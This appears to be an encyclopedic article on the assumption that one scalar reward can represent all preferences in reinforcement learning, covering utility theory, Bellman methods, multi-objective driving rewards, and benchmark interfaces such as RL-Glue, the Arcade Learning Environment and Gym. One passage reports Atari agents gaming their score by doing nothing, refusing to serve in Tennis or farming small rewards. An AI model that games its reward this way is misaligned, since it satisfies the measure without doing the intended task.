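# The assumption that one scalar reward can represent all preferences in reinforcement learning

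## What it means to reduce preferences to one reward number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward arrives after each action or, for a language model, usually after each complete answer. In nearly all of the field's algorithms and software, the reward is a scalar, meaning one real number. People want several things at once from a car, a reservoir or a chatbot, so somebody has to combine these aims into one number before learning can start. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that a scalar reward can capture any goal. Language models are often trained through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a scalar reward fitted to human judgements.

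### The parts of the problem

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university and must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. The driving program is the agent. The environment is everything the agent has to deal with, including the road, other cars, the weather and the battery. Several times a second, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state (position, speed, distance to the car ahead, charge left), and picks an action such as braking or steering left. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance because other drivers are unpredictable, and the agent receives a reward for that step.

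A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. For each state, it gives a probability to each possible action. The taxi may begin with a policy that steers at random, and it learns by changing the policy to get more reward.

The sum of the rewards over one episode, here one trip, is the return. Many algorithms discount it, which means that they multiply later rewards by a factor that shrinks with delay. Traffic varies from day to day, so the same policy earns different returns on different trips, and algorithms compare policies by their expected return:

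J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here π is the policy, r₁ to r_T are the rewards of a trip with T steps, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes.

A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the latest step.

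Expected return ranks all policies in a single order. For any two policies, either one scores higher or they tie, so a learning algorithm can always determine whether a change improved the policy.

### Three aims, one number

Suppose the taxi company's engineers subtract 1 point for every minute of the trip, 0.5 points for every kilowatt-hour and 30 points for every near-collision. One near-collision then lowers the reward as much as 30 minutes of travel. The table shows how two invented driving styles score under these penalties, and how they score when the penalty for a near-collision rises to 300 points.

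| Style | Minutes per trip | Energy (kWh) | Near-collisions per 1,000 trips | Expected return at 30 points | Expected return at 300 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 20 | 3.0 | 20 | −22.10 | −27.50 |
| Gentle | 24 | 2.6 | 5 | −25.45 | −26.80 |

The taxi learns to drive briskly when the value is 30 points and gently when it is 300, with the switch at about 253. It can't learn from driving between the airport and the university whether the right value is above or below 253. Somebody chooses the value, and the learner treats it as a fixed part of its environment.

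A single total also doesn't show how much each objective contributed to it. A trip that scores −50 may have been slow, or it may have been quick and nearly ended in a crash. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* with a household robot that breaks a vase. If its owner asks why it didn't swerve, a robot with one scalar value can report only that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. A robot with a separate value for each objective could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute the 0.5% estimate or the priority the robot gave to avoiding the dog over saving the vase.

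Published driving rewards contain exchange rates of the same kind. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train simulated cars on a weighted sum of terms. In their "careful-driver" setting, a car gains 1 point for reaching the goal and 0.0025 points per second for progress. It loses 1 point for running a red light, 3 points plus a tenth of its speed for a collision, and 0.05 points for each 0.3-second training step spent braking or accelerating harder than 3 m/s². Running one red light, or spending twenty steps braking or accelerating that hard, therefore cancels one arrival. A collision cancels at least three arrivals, or 20 minutes of undiscounted progress, although an episode lasts no more than 20 seconds.

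The policy in this system receives the weights as an input. During training, the simulator draws them at random for each car, so one network learns many driving styles. The network learns how to drive under each set of weights, but people choose which set to use after training. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) used the same technique to get aggressive, normal and cautious drivers from one network by changing only ten reward weights. The aggressive cars tended to drive faster and overtake more, though some cars did not behave as intended.

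Designers often choose the weights by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues corresponded with research teams about their driving rewards. All eight teams that described their design process had written down a weighted sum, then repeatedly adjusted its weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) reports the same procedure, with weights ranging from 20 for collisions down to 0.01. It can also be unclear how to measure the quantities being weighted. Comfort has no established measure for use in a driving reward, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and penalizing hard braking, as some designers do to account for comfort, can reduce safety.

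### Vector reward, scalarisation and Pareto-optimality

A vector reward keeps one number for each objective. With only time and energy as objectives, the brisk style takes 20 minutes and uses 3.0 kWh, the gentle style takes 24 minutes and uses 2.6 kWh, and a third, erratic style takes 25 minutes and uses 3.1 kWh. The erratic style is worse than the other two on both objectives, so it ranks last whatever the relative worth of time and energy. The vectors alone don't determine whether brisk or gentle is better overall, because each is better on one objective.

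An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. Brisk and gentle are Pareto-optimal here, but erratic is not.

To choose between brisk and gentle, someone has to supply a scalarisation, a rule that turns several objectives into one number. A linear scalarisation is a weighted sum. If a kilowatt-hour counts as much as 5 minutes, brisk totals 35 minutes and gentle 37, so brisk is the better choice. If a kilowatt-hour counts as much as 15 minutes, the totals are 65 and 63, so gentle is better. The two styles tie when a kilowatt-hour counts as much as 10 minutes.

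The single number a learner maximises can combine several objectives nonlinearly. The driving reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress along the route by factors for lane position, speed, time to collision and comfort, so doing badly on any one of these reduces the reward for progress. A collision replaces the return for a whole 32-step stretch with −5.

### Four assumptions inside the number

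Using the taxi's reward to represent what people want from the taxi involves four assumptions, each of which can be false while the others are true.

Reducing a person's preferences to one reward number assumes that all of their aims trade off on one scale. For a passenger, some saving of time would make up for a slightly higher risk of a crash, and some saving of energy would make up for an extra minute of travel. The assumption fails for a passenger who would accept no added risk to a pedestrian, however much time it saved. A scalar can represent indifference between two trips, but it cannot represent a passenger who is unable to compare them, a case that Bowling and colleagues distinguish from indifference.

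A reward that ignores the occasion applies the same trade-offs in every situation. It therefore misrepresents a passenger who would trade minutes for energy at one rate on an ordinary day and at another on the way to an important meeting. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) handles such changes by switching rewards. When the passenger asks for comfort, the reward gives less weight to speed than in the fast mode and subtracts the square of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Another remedy, which Knox and colleagues point to, is to include the context in what the agent observes, so that one reward function can cover many contexts.

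Using a single reward for several people assumes that their preferences can be compared and added on a common scale. A taxi affects pedestrians, cyclists, residents, the manufacturer and the regulator as well as the passenger, and a single reward has to give each of them a weight. The assumption is false if there is no common unit in which one person's gain can offset another's loss. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit, with prices based on what people would pay for each outcome. The US Department of Transportation already does something similar when it assesses safety measures, and in 2020 it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Money works as a common unit only if a dollar counts the same no matter who would pay it.

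The return is a sum of rewards over steps, so the value of a trip has to equal the total value of its parts. That is false if how bad an event is depends on what came before it, as when a second near-collision frightens a passenger far more than the first. The sum can also mislead when the parts are badly chosen. Knox and colleagues compare two taxi services using a reward equal to the share of the route completed. One always drops its passengers halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, yet Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. A designer can fix this by rewarding only arrival, but then a passenger dropped one street short of the destination counts the same as one the taxi never picked up.

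### A suitable scalar and the scalar in use

To say that a suitable scalar reward exists is to say that some assignment of numbers would rank every policy as the people concerned would rank it. It is a separate claim that the numbers in a particular program are suitable. For example, some penalty per near-collision may represent the taxi company's preferences, even if the engineers' penalty of 30 points is wrong.

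Knox and colleagues tested the second claim on driving rewards that researchers had published between 2017 and 2020. For nine of these, they could estimate the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and of a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher return. They then calculated how often a car could crash, among otherwise successful trips, before its expected return fell to that of the parked car. By their rough estimates, none of the nine rewards gave the parked car a higher return than a car that crashed as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States, though one came from a racing game and was never meant for real roads.

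The same calculation works on the "careful-driver" weights of Rowe and colleagues. A parked car earns about 0, an arrival about 1 and a low-speed crash about −3. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking earn the same average reward when p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 0, which gives p = 0.75, or one crash for every three arrivals. Rowe and colleagues use these weights to train a driver in a simulator over very short episodes, not to state the risk they would accept on a road.

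One practical argument for lenient crash penalties is that a harsh penalty may teach an agent that still crashes often never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The exact weights of the reward terms also do not always matter. *Driving is a Game* (2025), which presents a planner for self-driving cars, reports that changing the weights had only a slight effect on its results on a difficult benchmark, whereas removing a whole term, especially the one for progress, made them noticeably worse.

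A large enough collision penalty would have put the parked car ahead of the crash in all seven failing rewards, so their bad weights don't disprove the claim that a suitable reward exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that for some tasks no Markov reward exists, and gave efficient algorithms that determine whether one exists and construct it if so. The algorithms rely on the designer's description of the task, so if that description is wrong, any reward they construct will be for the wrong task. Bowling and colleagues started from preferences over whole histories of interaction and found five conditions that hold exactly when a Markov reward can represent those preferences. Four of the five come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, published in 1944.

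## 1944 to 2004: from utility theory to the reward hypothesis

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive a number for each outcome from a person's choices. In the 1950s, Richard Bellman showed how to choose a series of actions that maximises an expected sum of numbers. In the 1980s, reinforcement learning researchers found ways for a program to learn such choices from experience. In 2004, Sutton stated the assumption behind these methods as an explicit claim about goals, the reward hypothesis.

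### Utility as one number per outcome

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from choices between lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance. For example, a taxi passenger might prefer arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to crashing. We can set the utility of arriving on time to 1 and the utility of crashing to 0. The utility of arriving late is then the probability p at which the passenger is indifferent between arriving late for certain and a lottery that gets them there on time with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash. If they are indifferent at p = 0.99999, arriving late has a utility of 0.99999.

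These numbers also determine how the passenger should rank other rides. A ride that never crashes but is late half the time has an expected utility of 0.999995. The passenger should find it exactly as good as a ride that is never late but crashes once in 200,000 trips.

As Bowling and colleagues restate the theorem, a person's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks all lotteries as that person does. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the ranking unchanged. Two passengers' utilities therefore have no common unit.

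Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences and derived a numerical utility from them. The designer of a reinforcement learning system usually writes down the reward first and accepts whatever ranking of policies follows from it.

### Early theories without a single number

Other mathematicians soon developed theories that did not reduce everything to one number. In a 1953 report for the RAND Corporation, Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity condition, under which the passenger above must accept some tiny risk of a crash to avoid being late. His utilities are lists of numbers compared in dictionary order, so the second entry matters only if the first entries are equal. A passenger with such preferences always picks the ride with the lower crash risk and considers lateness only when the risks are exactly the same.

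In 1956, the statistician David Blackwell studied repeated games in which each round's payoff is a vector. The player tries to bring the average payoff into a target set, whatever the opponent does. The set might contain all averages of at most 20 minutes and 3 kWh per trip. The player has to know which averages are acceptable but doesn't have to rank them.

In 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann dropped another condition, completeness, which requires a person to be able to compare any two lotteries. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) notes his objection that this asks too much of people. In Aumann's theory, if a person prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery always has the higher utility, but one lottery can also have a higher utility than another when the person is unable to compare them.

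### Dynamic programming and the sum of rewards

Bellman's method, dynamic programming, finds the best series of actions without checking every possible series. A taxi that passes 20 junctions, with two choices at each, has about a million possible routes, but many of them pass through the same places. If the taxi can be in at most 10 places at each stage, dynamic programming needs only about 20 × 10 × 2 = 400 calculations.

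It works backwards from the destination. The value of a state, written V(s), is the expected return from that state onward. Once the values of the states one step ahead are known, the Bellman equation gives the best value of the current state:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum Σ is over all possible next states, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The equation computes the total for each action and keeps the largest.

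Dynamic programming can work backwards because the return is a sum. Any reward the taxi earned before a junction adds the same amount to the total for both turns, so the better turn doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the junction.

Utility theory gives one number to a whole trip and doesn't require that number to be a sum of rewards for each step. Bowling and colleagues show how to convert a utility for whole trips into rewards for steps by setting each step's reward to the change in utility it brings. These rewards add up to the right total, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it, whereas the Bellman equation requires a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

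In 1960, Ronald Howard, an engineer at MIT, published policy iteration, another way to solve the same equation. It computes the value of every state under the current policy, changes the policy to take the action that looks best in each state given those values, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

Both methods need the transition probabilities in advance. In an interview published as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton described dynamic programming as a tiny corner of engineering that computed reward-maximising policies but did not learn. He came to the field from the psychology of animal learning, and he recalled being surprised that artificial intelligence researchers said so little about reward and penalty when animals obviously learn from both.

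### Predicting needs no scalar

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in 1988, estimates values from experience. After each step, it compares its old estimate for the state with the reward it received plus its estimate for the next state. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner then moves V(s) by a small fraction of the error.

This calculation doesn't require the reward to be a single number. Suppose the taxi estimates at one junction that the rest of the trip will take 12 minutes and 2.0 kWh. It drives for one minute, uses 0.1 kWh and reaches a traffic jam, where it estimates that the remainder will take 14 minutes and 1.8 kWh. Without discounting, the errors are 1 + 14 − 12 = 3 minutes and 0.1 + 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.1 kWh. If the learner corrects its estimates by a tenth of each error, the new estimates for the first junction are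 12.3 minutes and 1.99 kWh. Each estimate is updated separately, so the taxi could track twenty quantities in the same way without anyone deciding how to weigh them against each other.

### Choosing needs a ranking

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis in 1989, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and updates it like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

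The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The difference from temporal-difference learning is the maximum over the next actions a′.

Suppose the reward has one component for punctuality and one for comfort, and the two actions in the next state have values of (3, 1) and (1, 3). Neither vector is larger in both components, so the maximum is undefined until someone supplies a ranking. Taking the maximum of each component separately gives (3, 3), which neither action can achieve, and passing this value back would make the learner overestimate earlier states too. If punctuality counts twice as much as comfort, the totals are 7 and 5, so the first action is better. Reversing the weights makes the second action better, and equal weights produce a tie.

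The ranking affects the learned values as well as the final choice of action, because Q-learning uses the maximum to calculate the value of every earlier state. A table of vector values learned under one set of weights is therefore generally wrong for another.

Policy-gradient methods, which Ronald Williams developed in a 1992 paper, adjust the policy directly. After an action, the learner compares the return with a baseline, such as the average return. If the return was higher, the learner makes the action more probable, and if it was lower, less probable:

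θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, G is the return and b is the baseline. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable. The advantage, G − b, determines whether θ moves in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

If the learner chooses each of the same two actions half the time, the average return is (2, 2), and the first action has an advantage of (+1, −1). The learner should choose that action more often to improve punctuality, but less often to improve comfort. With equal weights, the two changes cancel exactly. If an action beats the baseline on both objectives, the learner should choose it more often under any positive weights, but the size of the change can still depend on the weights.

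The table shows which part of each method works on a vector and which part requires a ranking. It includes Sarsa, a 1994 variant of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent takes next.

| Method | Works separately for each objective | Requires a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration (Bellman) | Adding the reward to the value of the next state | Taking the maximum over actions |
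| Policy iteration (Howard) | Computing the values of the current policy | Switching to the best action in each state |
| Temporal-difference learning | The whole update | Nothing |
| Sarsa | The whole update | Choosing which action to take |
| Q-learning | Adding the reward to the value of the next action | Taking the maximum in the update, and choosing which action to take |
| Policy gradient | Estimating one gradient for each objective | Combining the gradients into one change to the policy |

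Genetic algorithms keep the best of many policies and vary them at random. They don't estimate values, but they too need a ranking to decide which policies to keep.

In 1998, Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári proposed a multi-criteria form of reinforcement learning that uses a fixed ordering to compare vectors of values rather than single numbers. Bowling and colleagues credit them with giving the first conditions under which standard results, such as the Bellman equation, carry over to this setting. One possible ordering is Hausner's dictionary ordering, which uses the second objective only to break ties in the first. In practice, learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so a learner that follows this ordering will hardly ever use the second objective.

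### Why a weighted sum fits the Bellman equation

With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the designer combines the objectives before or after adding up the rewards. Let w be the list of weights, and let w·r be the weighted sum of the components of the reward vector r. For a whole episode,

w·(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) = w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + …

Suppose punctuality has a weight of 2 and comfort a weight of 1. The next reward is (1, 0), and the value of the next state is (2, 2). Without discounting, adding the vectors first gives (3, 2), which has a weighted sum of 8. Weighting each vector first gives 2 and 6, which also add up to 8. The order also makes no difference when averaging over random outcomes. A designer can therefore convert the vector into a scalar at every step and run any standard algorithm on the result.

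A nonlinear rule generally lacks this property. Suppose a passenger scores a trip by the smaller of its punctuality and comfort totals. The first stretch of road yields (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability. The taxi then reaches a junction where one road yields (2, 0) and the other (0, 2). If it takes the road that makes up for the first stretch, the totals are (2, 2) and the trip scores 2. If it takes the other road, the totals are 4 and 0, in some order, and the trip scores 0.

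The better road depends on what happened before the junction, so the taxi's current position is no longer enough to choose it. Applying the passenger's rule to each stretch separately doesn't help, because every stretch scores 0 on its own. A policy based only on the taxi's position scores 1 on average, whereas one that also takes the first stretch into account always scores 2.

The same problem can arise with a single objective. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between an action that gives a reward of 0 and one that gives 1. The designer wants a return that is high on average and varies little, and scores the agent by its average return minus four times the variance of the return. An agent that always chooses 1 gets a return of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5.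 An agent that chooses the opposite of its first reward always gets a return of 1, so it scores 1. Only an agent that remembers the first reward can follow the second policy.

The usual remedy is to add the running totals to the state. The program can then apply the passenger's rule once, at the end of the trip, and use the result as a scalar reward. The Bellman equation holds again, but if each of two totals can take 100 values, the number of states can grow by a factor of 10,000.

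With a nonlinear rule, the designer also has to decide whether to apply it to each trip or to the average totals. A weighted sum gives the same average score either way. Suppose half of a taxi's trips end with totals of (4, 0) and the other half with (0, 4). Every trip scores 0 by the passenger's rule, but the average totals are (2, 2), which would score 2.

Some nonlinear rules fit a modified Bellman equation. Howard and James Matheson studied one in 1972, in which utility is an exponential function of the return. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. Without discounting, past rewards therefore multiply the score of every option by the same positive factor and can't change which option is best. This rule can represent caution about risk, but it still depends on a scalar return.

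### Sutton's hypothesis and Littman's part in it

According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. The hypothesis is that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". Sutton called this signal reward.

Authors credit the idea differently. Taha names only Sutton. DeepMind's summary of *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a paper that the computer scientist Michael Littman co-wrote, calls it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis" and cites statements by Sutton from 2004 and Littman from 2017. Bowling and colleagues put both names under the hypothesis in the slides for their paper.

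The sentence combines the two older ideas: the expected value, which von Neumann and Morgenstern used to rank lotteries, and the cumulative sum, which Bellman's method maximises. The word "received" does not specify where the number comes from. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between a reward that the agent can compute from its own observations and one that an outside observer, such as its designer, supplies.

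The phrase "well thought of" is the hardest to interpret. Bowling and colleagues read it strictly, so that the hypothesis is true only if, for every goal, some reward and discount rank all policies exactly as the goal does. A single counterexample would refute this version. A looser reading, which would hold despite many counterexamples, is that reward is a useful way to think about goals even if it sometimes ranks policies slightly wrongly.

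Sutton and Andrew Barto included the hypothesis in their standard textbook, where it supports the definition of the agent's goal in an MDP. They acknowledged that the idea might look limiting but defended it with examples of tasks where it had worked well. In an exercise, they also asked readers to think of goal-directed tasks that the MDP framework could not represent. They explained, in a passage that Abel and colleagues quote, that an agent whose goal is to maximise reward always tries to increase it but need never reach the maximum.

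The hypothesis gave researchers a reason to treat reinforcement learning as a route to artificial intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if he was right and maximising reward covers every goal, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. Sutton made the same connection in the AIhub interview, where he called reward "a modern way to formulate the goal". He added that reward specifies the problem but not how to solve it.

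Sutton accepted in that interview that the idea can seem demeaning, as though life were only about pleasure and pain arriving as scalar signals. He compared it to the discovery that people are made of atoms, which he does not find demeaning. Taha describes a 2023 discussion with the philosopher Julia Haas in which the speakers distinguished reward from pleasure and pain. For example, an athlete may endure painful training to reach a later goal. Sutton and Haas did not agree on exactly how reward relates to pleasure and pain.

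Littman himself raised doubts about the hypothesis. Bochman (2022), in *Markov Decision Processes*, summarises a guest lecture that Littman gave for an online course. Littman said that people who accept the hypothesis must still decide what rewards agents should maximise and design algorithms that maximise them. He used a car's air conditioning to show why choosing rewards is difficult. Running it uses fuel, which is easy to measure, but the comfort it brings is hard to quantify, and each passenger may want something different.

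Even a simple goal can be expressed with more than one scalar reward. Littman compared a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise with a reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives. Without discounting, the first gives the agent no reason to hurry, since arriving after 10 steps gives the same return as arriving after 100. The second makes speed matter, but any policy with a chance of getting stuck forever has an expected return of minus infinity. A policy that gets stuck once in a million attempts therefore has the same expected return as one that gets stuck half the time.

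Littman also listed cases that a cumulative reward may not capture, including aversion to risk and the wish for varied behaviour. He questioned whether the hypothesis fits high-level human behaviour, because good people do not pursue one goal single-mindedly and may need time to work out which goals they should have. Bochman found the lecture disappointing because it raised many questions without answering them. He suggested that agents could pursue several goals instead, but noted that conflicts between goals would make it harder to decide what to do.

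### From hypothesis to working assumption

Abel and colleagues describe the reward hypothesis as a tool for organising thought about goals, much like the hypothesis in economics that people maximise expected utility. They count it among the "dogmas" in their title but say it isn't a dogma as Sutton first stated it. They think researchers now often treat it as a presupposition that frames the whole field, as the Church-Turing thesis, a claim about what any computer can compute, frames the study of computation.

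Using a scalar reward was attractive because it let researchers write their problem as a standard MDP and use results already proved for MDPs. Every standard MDP has at least one optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and efficient dynamic programming algorithms can find it. A theory of learning from noisy samples, which dates from 1951, later helped researchers prove that Q-learning converges to the right values.

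Later statements of the hypothesis sometimes leave out Sutton's qualification, "well thought of". A 2025 introductory lecture at the University of Edinburgh gives the hypothesis as "All goals can be described by" the maximisation of expected cumulative scalar reward. Without the qualification, a proposal about how to think about goals reads as a general fact about them. Students who meet the hypothesis in this form cannot tell from the wording that the scalar might be an approximation.

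Researchers also commonly assume that a suitable reward is available, though the reward hypothesis does not claim this. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, observes that most research presumes a meaningful reward signal at every moment and in any environment. That signal usually exists because someone programmed a function that turns observations and actions into rewards. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if someone must first define such a function for each new environment.

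## 2009 to 2024: benchmarks and software make reward a single float

A learning program receives its reward through an interface, which sets the content and format of the data that the program and the simulated task exchange. From 2009 onwards, the interfaces that researchers shared most widely represented the reward as a single float, a computer's usual way of storing a real number. Anyone who designed a task for these interfaces had to combine its objectives into one number before the learner received any reward, whether or not they accepted Sutton's hypothesis.

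### RL-Glue and the single reward field

In the 2000s, researchers wrote agents and environments in incompatible software, so reproducing a colleague's experiment was slow and sometimes impossible. *RL-Glue* (Tanner and White, 2009) presented a standard interface that let an agent written in one language run in an environment written in another. Tanner, White and Sutton (2009) trace the interface to a 1996 project by Sutton and Juan Carlos Santamaria.

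At each step, an RL-Glue environment receives an action and returns an observation and a reward. The observation is whatever the agent can perceive of the state and can have any number of entries, but the reward has only one. Before the first step, the environment can also send the agent a line of text that describes the task. For Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, this line gives ranges for the car's position and velocity, three possible actions, and a range for the reward, from −1 to 0.

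The developers explained why in the 2007 edition of RL-Glue's *Task Spec Language*. They wrote that by the reward hypothesis "there is only ever one reward signal", so fields for the number and type of rewards were meaningless, and they left both out of the format. Sutton had proposed the hypothesis three years earlier as a way to think about goals.

The format had other limits. For a Tetris task in a 2008 competition, the organisers wanted to tell agents the width and height of the board. The format had no place for these, so they added two observations that never changed, which they called an ugly fix. The autumn 2008 edition added a free-text field for extra information but kept the single range for rewards.

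RL-Glue's developers expected researchers to reduce their results to one number too. In an example from the RL-Glue protocol, a program adds up the rewards in each episode, averages the totals over 1,000 episodes and then averages again over 100 runs to get "one overall measure of performance".

### Atari scores as rewards

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connects learning programs to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. In most games, the reward for a step is the change in the score since the previous step. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that an independent party had created, so that experimenters' biases could not shape the test. Game scores meet this condition because each game's designer decided how many points each event was worth, long before anyone used the game to compare algorithms.

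An agent can score well without playing well. In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, an agent that did nothing outscored every learning agent that Bellemare and colleagues tried, because it avoided losing points. A Tennis player can make the game last forever by refusing to serve, so the software can end an episode after a set number of frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) reports that in some other games, an agent can get its best score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human would consider the main goal. The paper's experiments still used the score because it was the most common measure.

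Scores also vary widely in scale between games. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) notes that the highest possible score ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. This is a problem for any method that learns from the temporal-difference error. If the rewards and value estimates are a thousand times larger, the errors are too, so a step size that works in one game can make learning unstable in another.

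### Reward clipping

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from the screen. To use the same network design and settings for seven games, the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, and left zeros alone. This clipping limited the size of the errors, so one step size worked for all seven games. They acknowledged that it could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

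Some earlier Atari agents had instead divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward they received. That changes only the unit, so it doesn't affect the ranking of policies, just as changing the unit of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities doesn't affect the ranking of choices. Clipping can change the ranking. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100. An agent that has time to eat either three pellets or one ghost should choose the ghost, because the pellets total only 75 points. After clipping, the three pellets are worth 3 and the ghost 1, so the agent does better by choosing the pellets.

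Clipping did less damage to results than this example suggests, because in many Atari games collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, happens to be a good strategy. But *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that clipping makes a few games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve and limits the achievable score in others.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* tested Pop-Art, a method that handles large scores without changing the task by continually rescaling the values the network is learning. Across 57 games, the typical size of the network's updates varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping, almost 10,000 with clipping, and less than 100 with Pop-Art on unclipped rewards. Agents still did worse in some games when they learned from the true rewards, because that was a different problem from the clipped one.

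Researchers still clip rewards. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), agents train on clipped rewards but the published results use the full game score, so researchers judge the agents by a different scalar from the one they maximise. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that discounting creates a similar mismatch, because most agents learn to maximise a discounted return but papers on Atari report the undiscounted total.

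### Averaging over games

To compare algorithms on dozens of games at once, researchers convert each game score into a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

An agent that does no better than random play gets 0, and one that matches the human player gets 1. The table applies this formula to results that Bellemare and colleagues published for two learning methods, BASS and LSH, which differ in how they represent the screen. The human scores come from a beginner.

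| Game | BASS | LSH | Random play | Human beginner | BASS, normalised | LSH, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 860 | 987 | 288 | 620 | 1.72 | 2.11 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 509 | 108 | 156 | 11.60 | 8.35 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 3,836 | 712 | 6,087 | 1.07 | 0.58 |
| Zaxxon | 2,069 | 3,365 | 0 | 820 | 2.52 | 4.10 |

Each method scores higher in two of the four games. BASS has the higher mean, 4.23 against 3.79, but LSH has the higher median, 3.10 against 2.12. Seaquest dominates the means because the beginner scored only 48 points more than random play, so each extra point adds 1/48 to the normalised score, compared with 1/5,375 in H.E.R.O. Boxing, a fifth game with published scores, can't be included because the beginner did slightly worse than random play, so the formula would give better agents lower scores.

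The games in such a benchmark are like the objectives in a vector reward. If BASS and LSH are the only two methods, both are Pareto-optimal, and choosing between mean and median means choosing a scalarisation. Bellemare and colleagues saw in 2012 that summarising results across such varied games needed more attention. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later extension of it, on several subsets of the Atari games and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the subset.

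### Gym and Gymnasium

In 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a collection of environments with a common Python interface, including Atari games, board games and simulated robots. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) defined an algorithm's final performance as its average reward per episode after training. OpenAI's website had a scoreboard for every environment. Brockman and colleagues said the scoreboards were meant to help people share code and ideas rather than compete. They also wanted researchers to report how quickly an algorithm learned.

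The central function in Gym is `step`, which takes an action and returns what happened. In the later documentation of Gym, it returns data of this type:

`Tuple[ObsType, float, bool, bool, dict]`

`ObsType` is a placeholder that lets the environment's designer choose the format of the observation, but the reward must be a `float`. The two `bool` values indicate whether and why the episode has ended. The `dict`, called `info`, holds diagnostic information, and the documentation suggests that it could include "individual reward terms that are combined to produce the total reward". A designer can therefore keep the separate terms, but only in `info`, which standard learning algorithms ignore.

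Gymnasium, from the Farama Foundation, is the maintained successor to Gym. *Gymnasium* (Kwiatkowski, Towers and colleagues, 2024) describes "spaces" for observations and actions, including dictionaries, tuples, sequences and graphs. One observation could combine a camera image, a sentence and a map of the road network. Gymnasium defines an environment mainly by two functions plus an observation space and an action space. It has no reward space, and in its formal model the reward function maps each transition to one real number.

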